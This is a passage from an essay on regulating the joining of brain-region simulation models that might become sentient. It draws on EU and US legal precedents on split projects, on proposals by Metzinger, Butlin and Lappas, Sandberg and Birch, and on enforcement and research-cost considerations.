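The rule would apply to the whole running system, regardless of who built its parts, or whether it grew or someone joined it together. The fifth laboratory would have to apply for review before running its four models together with feedback. The 90-region models would be exempt, as would models that pass output in only one direction. The Fugaku simulation and Spaun would need a review, though Spaun's might be short. The reviewers would weigh harm and benefit, and could use functional tests at low coupling strengths to check the laboratory's claims.

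This seems better than any of the designs alone, but it has gaps. A builder could describe CyberChild's 21 units per region as neurons, which would bring it under the rule, or as averages for groups of cells, which would exempt it. The feedback condition also favours theories that require loops. A higher-order theorist who thinks monitoring needs no return path would want the regulator to examine a one-way link from the visual model to the prefrontal one. In such cases, the regulator could ask for a short notice instead of a full review.

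### How other laws treat divided projects

Governments have faced a similar problem with forests, companies and railways, where people can divide one large project into parts that each seem too small to examine.

*Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (1999) concerned a European directive that required an environmental assessment for projects likely to have significant effects because of their nature, size or location. Ireland had exempted projects below a certain size: 70 hectares for planting new forest, 50 for extracting peat and 100 for reclaiming land. The European Court of Justice ruled that Ireland was wrong to consider only size, since even a small project can do serious damage in a sensitive place. It also ruled that Ireland had failed to ensure that developers couldn't avoid assessment by splitting their projects.

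One example was the Burren, an area of limestone pavement rich in plants and archaeological remains. A survey there had counted 59 new reclamation sites covering 256 hectares, an average of just over four hectares each. Bulldozers had destroyed pavement and ancient remains, and no one had carried out an assessment.

The rule on forests already added up neighbouring land that the same applicant had planted within three years. But the Court noted that different developers could plant next to one another without assessment, as long as each stayed under 70 hectares. This is much like the case of the four laboratories, so on the Court's reasoning, a regulator should consider what permitted models could do together, even if they come from different groups. Ireland objected that nobody had proved abuse of its limits. The Court replied that the wording of the law was enough, because the directive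 was meant to prevent damage rather than repair it later. For the same reason, a region-by-region rule would be defective even before anyone had joined two models.

The European Commission lost its argument about sheep farming because, although unrestrained growth in flocks could damage the land, it hadn't shown that this kind of farming counted as a "project". A laboratory that slowly turned up a coupling strength might escape regulation in a similar way, because there would be no single act for a regulator to examine. This is a reason to write the rule about running systems rather than acts of coupling.

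The European Union's merger regulation (2004) shows how a rule can add up steps over time. Companies must notify the European Commission before merging if their sales are large enough. Under the main test, their combined worldwide sales must exceed €5 billion, and at least two of them must each have EU sales above €250 million. When a company sells only part of its business, only that part's sales count on the seller's side. Without a further rule, a seller could stay under the €250 million threshold by selling three divisions, each with EU sales of €100 million, to the same large buyer one at a time. So the regulation treats such deals between the same parties as one if they take place within two years. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* presents the article containing this rule as current law.

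A similar rule for brain models would cover a laboratory that took five regions from one supplier in 18 months. It wouldn't cover the fifth laboratory, which takes each model from a different supplier, because the European rule applies only to deals between the same parties. A laboratory could also avoid the rule by waiting until the two years had passed. The regulation is more helpful on who has to report. When one company takes control of another, the buyer must notify the Commission. Similarly, the fifth laboratory would have to report, since it knows what it is assembling, rather than scientists who published a model years earlier and may never hear about the joined system.

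American law has recently moved the other way. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned a planned 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of a remote part of Utah. According to Rieders Travis' *Administrative Law-NEPA-Deference to Administration*, which reproduces part of the opinion, the federal board responsible for the railway had written more than 3,600 pages about the project's environmental effects. A lower court wanted the board to consider the extra oil drilling and refining too. On 29 May 2025 the US Supreme Court ruled 8–0 that the board didn't have to, because these were separate projects.

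*The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* (Kranz and Perls, 2025) explains that agencies need not study other projects that are separate in time and place, or projects outside their authority that third parties would have to start. Courts should also defer to agencies about where one project ends and another begins. The Supreme Court left a limited exception for projects closely connected in both time and location, according to Mondaq's *Supreme Court Limits Scope of Environmental Review Under NEPA*.

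Under this approach, a regulator could approve a published visual model without speculating about what strangers might later attach to it. That seems fair to the publisher, provided somebody reviews the joined system. The Supreme Court assumed that other agencies would review the drilling and refining, but Kranz and Perls point out that it gave no evidence for this. They also think the decision blurs the line between separate projects and the unlawful division of a single one. In the hypothetical case there is no other agency, so nobody would review the joined system.

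The railway also resembles the fifth laboratory's software because both are built solely to connect things that already exist. Someone reviewing the software alone would find a program that reads numbers from one file and writes them to another. But the Supreme Court accepted that a project's own effects can count even when they occur far away, as when polluted water runs downriver. The activity that appears when the software connects the models is likewise an effect of the software. A rule on coupling should state this, so that nobody can argue the combined activity belongs to four separate projects.

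### What writers on artificial sentience have proposed

The strictest proposal is from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who in *Artificial Suffering* (2021) calls for a global ban until 2050 on research that "directly aims at or indirectly and knowingly risks" creating artificial consciousness. He argues that we have no good theory of consciousness or suffering, so we can't calculate the risk of creating suffering on a huge scale, and that it is unethical to take such a risk without being able to calculate it. The ban could end early or continue after 2050, depending on further research.

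Metzinger's wording would cover joining models if the people doing it knew the risk. But a region-by-region rule makes that knowledge harder to prove. The four original laboratories have official findings that their models feel nothing, and the fifth could say that it relied on those findings. Metzinger warns of a "risk of sudden synergy", but he means an unexpected meeting of scientific disciplines, not of finished models. A regulator could adapt the ban by presuming that anyone who joins detailed models with feedback knows there is a risk.

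Metzinger also lists four conditions that he thinks any system must meet to suffer, so that blocking any one of them would prevent suffering. The first is that the system is conscious, and another is that it has a conscious model of itself, because suffering involves experiencing something bad as one's own. A laboratory could in principle join its models without the connections that such a self-model requires, but nobody knows which connections those are.

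Butlin and Lappas reject the moratorium. They argue that identifying a necessary condition for consciousness would let companies design useful systems that are not conscious, and that conscious systems might arise by accident even if all research on consciousness stopped. Metzinger accepts part of this problem, noting that the research needed to prevent artificial suffering might be the first to produce it. *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) makes a different objection, that Metzinger's argument rests on a category error.

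Butlin and Lappas propose five principles instead of a ban, which research organisations would adopt voluntarily and publicly. Organisations should direct their research towards preventing mistreatment, develop conscious systems only under strict conditions, proceed in phases, share knowledge with some limits, and avoid overconfident statements. An organisation that comes to believe it has accidentally built a conscious system should generally pause and not deploy the system.

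The phased approach suits coupling well, although it wasn't proposed for that purpose. It asks organisations to understand the systems they have before building the next, because a system can have hidden capacities that a small change would unlock. The fifth laboratory could join two models, test them at low coupling strength with outside experts, and add the third only after the experts had studied the results. A weakness is that the principles apply to each organisation separately, so even if all four original laboratories followed them perfectly, the fifth might never have signed up.

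In a 2014 paper on emulations, Sandberg proposes a precautionary principle that we should assume an emulation could have the same mental properties as the brain it copies, and treat it accordingly. A mouse emulation would then deserve roughly the care we owe a mouse. Gizmodo reports that Sandberg suggested giving virtual mice virtual painkillers and thinking about the ethics of ending conscious programs. The principle applies to joined systems more naturally than Metzinger's ban does, because it is based on comparing the running system with a brain, regardless of who built the parts. But four regions of a mouse brain are not a whole animal, and nobody has experience of treating such a system well. It is also unclear how to give a painkiller to a system that lacks most of the circuits on which painkillers act.

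Sandberg also warns that institutions find it convenient to treat simulations as morally unproblematic, and that people then have motives to keep treating them that way. A permit for a model of one brain region could have this effect, so it might help if permits expired or stated plainly that they did not cover joined systems.

In his 2024 book *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch proposes a run-ahead principle for AI, under which regulation should go further than current risks justify, to account for credible future developments. On this view, a regulator should write a rule about coupling before any joined system is clearly a sentience candidate. The Fugaku simulation and the growth of connectomics make more realistic joined models a credible development, even though today's models may feel nothing.

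The principle doesn't determine how far ahead regulators should act, and someone who feared a slippery slope could use it to argue against every region model. But it supports cheap measures more clearly than expensive ones. Asking laboratories to report detailed joined models would cost them little now and give the regulator some experience before the systems become more worrying.

### Models that anyone can download

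All these proposals become harder to enforce once models are public. Eon built its virtual fly from models that other researchers had published, and the Stanford team intends to release its human brain models openly. A licence could require users to report any coupling, but anyone who ignored it would be hard to find, and nobody could recall the copies.

Butlin and Lappas think a team that believes it has built a conscious system should generally not publish the full technical details. This advice doesn't fit region models very well, because each one is apparently harmless and scientists learn a lot from sharing it. Restricting the coupling software and the table of weights would make more sense, but even this might not work for long. If a few channels carry most of what passes between two regions, as the experiments on V1 and V2 suggest, other groups might be able to estimate the weights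 themselves.

Supercomputer centres could also check whether a regulator had reviewed a project, since anyone joining several detailed biophysical simulations would have to request a lot of machine time. This check would miss people who joined digital twins on their own machines, because digital twins need less computing.

Responsibility is also spread out. It could fall on the four original teams, the programmer who wrote the software, the centre that ran it, and a student who later downloaded a copy. If all of them must report, each may assume another has. Giving the main duty to whoever runs the system avoids this, though it would help if the original teams described what inputs their models can safely receive.

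A regulator wouldn't have to rely entirely on reports. The Asilomar Conference proposed systematic monitoring of publications, conferences and funding to spot new capabilities in organoid research. A regulator could probably also find most academic work on joined models this way, because academics want people to know about their work, but would be less likely to find a company's private project.

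### What the rule would cost research

A broad rule would take a lot of work to administer even if everyone obeyed it. If a regulator spent one hour reviewing each of the 6,986 personal models in the 90-region set, the reviews would take a full-time official about four years. Researchers who use these models would have to wait for permission that nobody had a good reason to withhold.

Delays to more detailed joined models could matter more, because many brain diseases affect several regions at once. A model of the motor cortex alone can't show how changes in the thalamus respond to changes in the cortex. Delays could also affect laboratory animals. Sandberg (2015), in *How much should we care for virtual mice?*, expects computer simulations to replace many animal experiments and sees an emulation as the ideal laboratory animal. But he adds that an experiment too painful for a real mouse may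 be too painful for an emulated one. The models that could replace the most mice therefore also most need review.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a joined model would spare 1,000 mice from a painful experiment, that there is a 1 per cent chance it can suffer, and that if it can, each run would be as bad as the experiment is for one mouse. If the laboratory runs the model 1,000 times, the expected harm equals the suffering of 10 mice, so refusing permission would be much worse for animals than granting it. But simulations are easy to repeat, and the Parkinson's study with the motor cortex model used more than 100,000 runs. At 100,000 runs, the expected harm equals that of the experiment on 1,000 mice, and at 200,000 it is twice as great. A run of a few simulated seconds would probably be less bad than days of pain in a real animal, which would raise the break-even point. Even so, a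 permit for a joined model should limit the number and length of runs.
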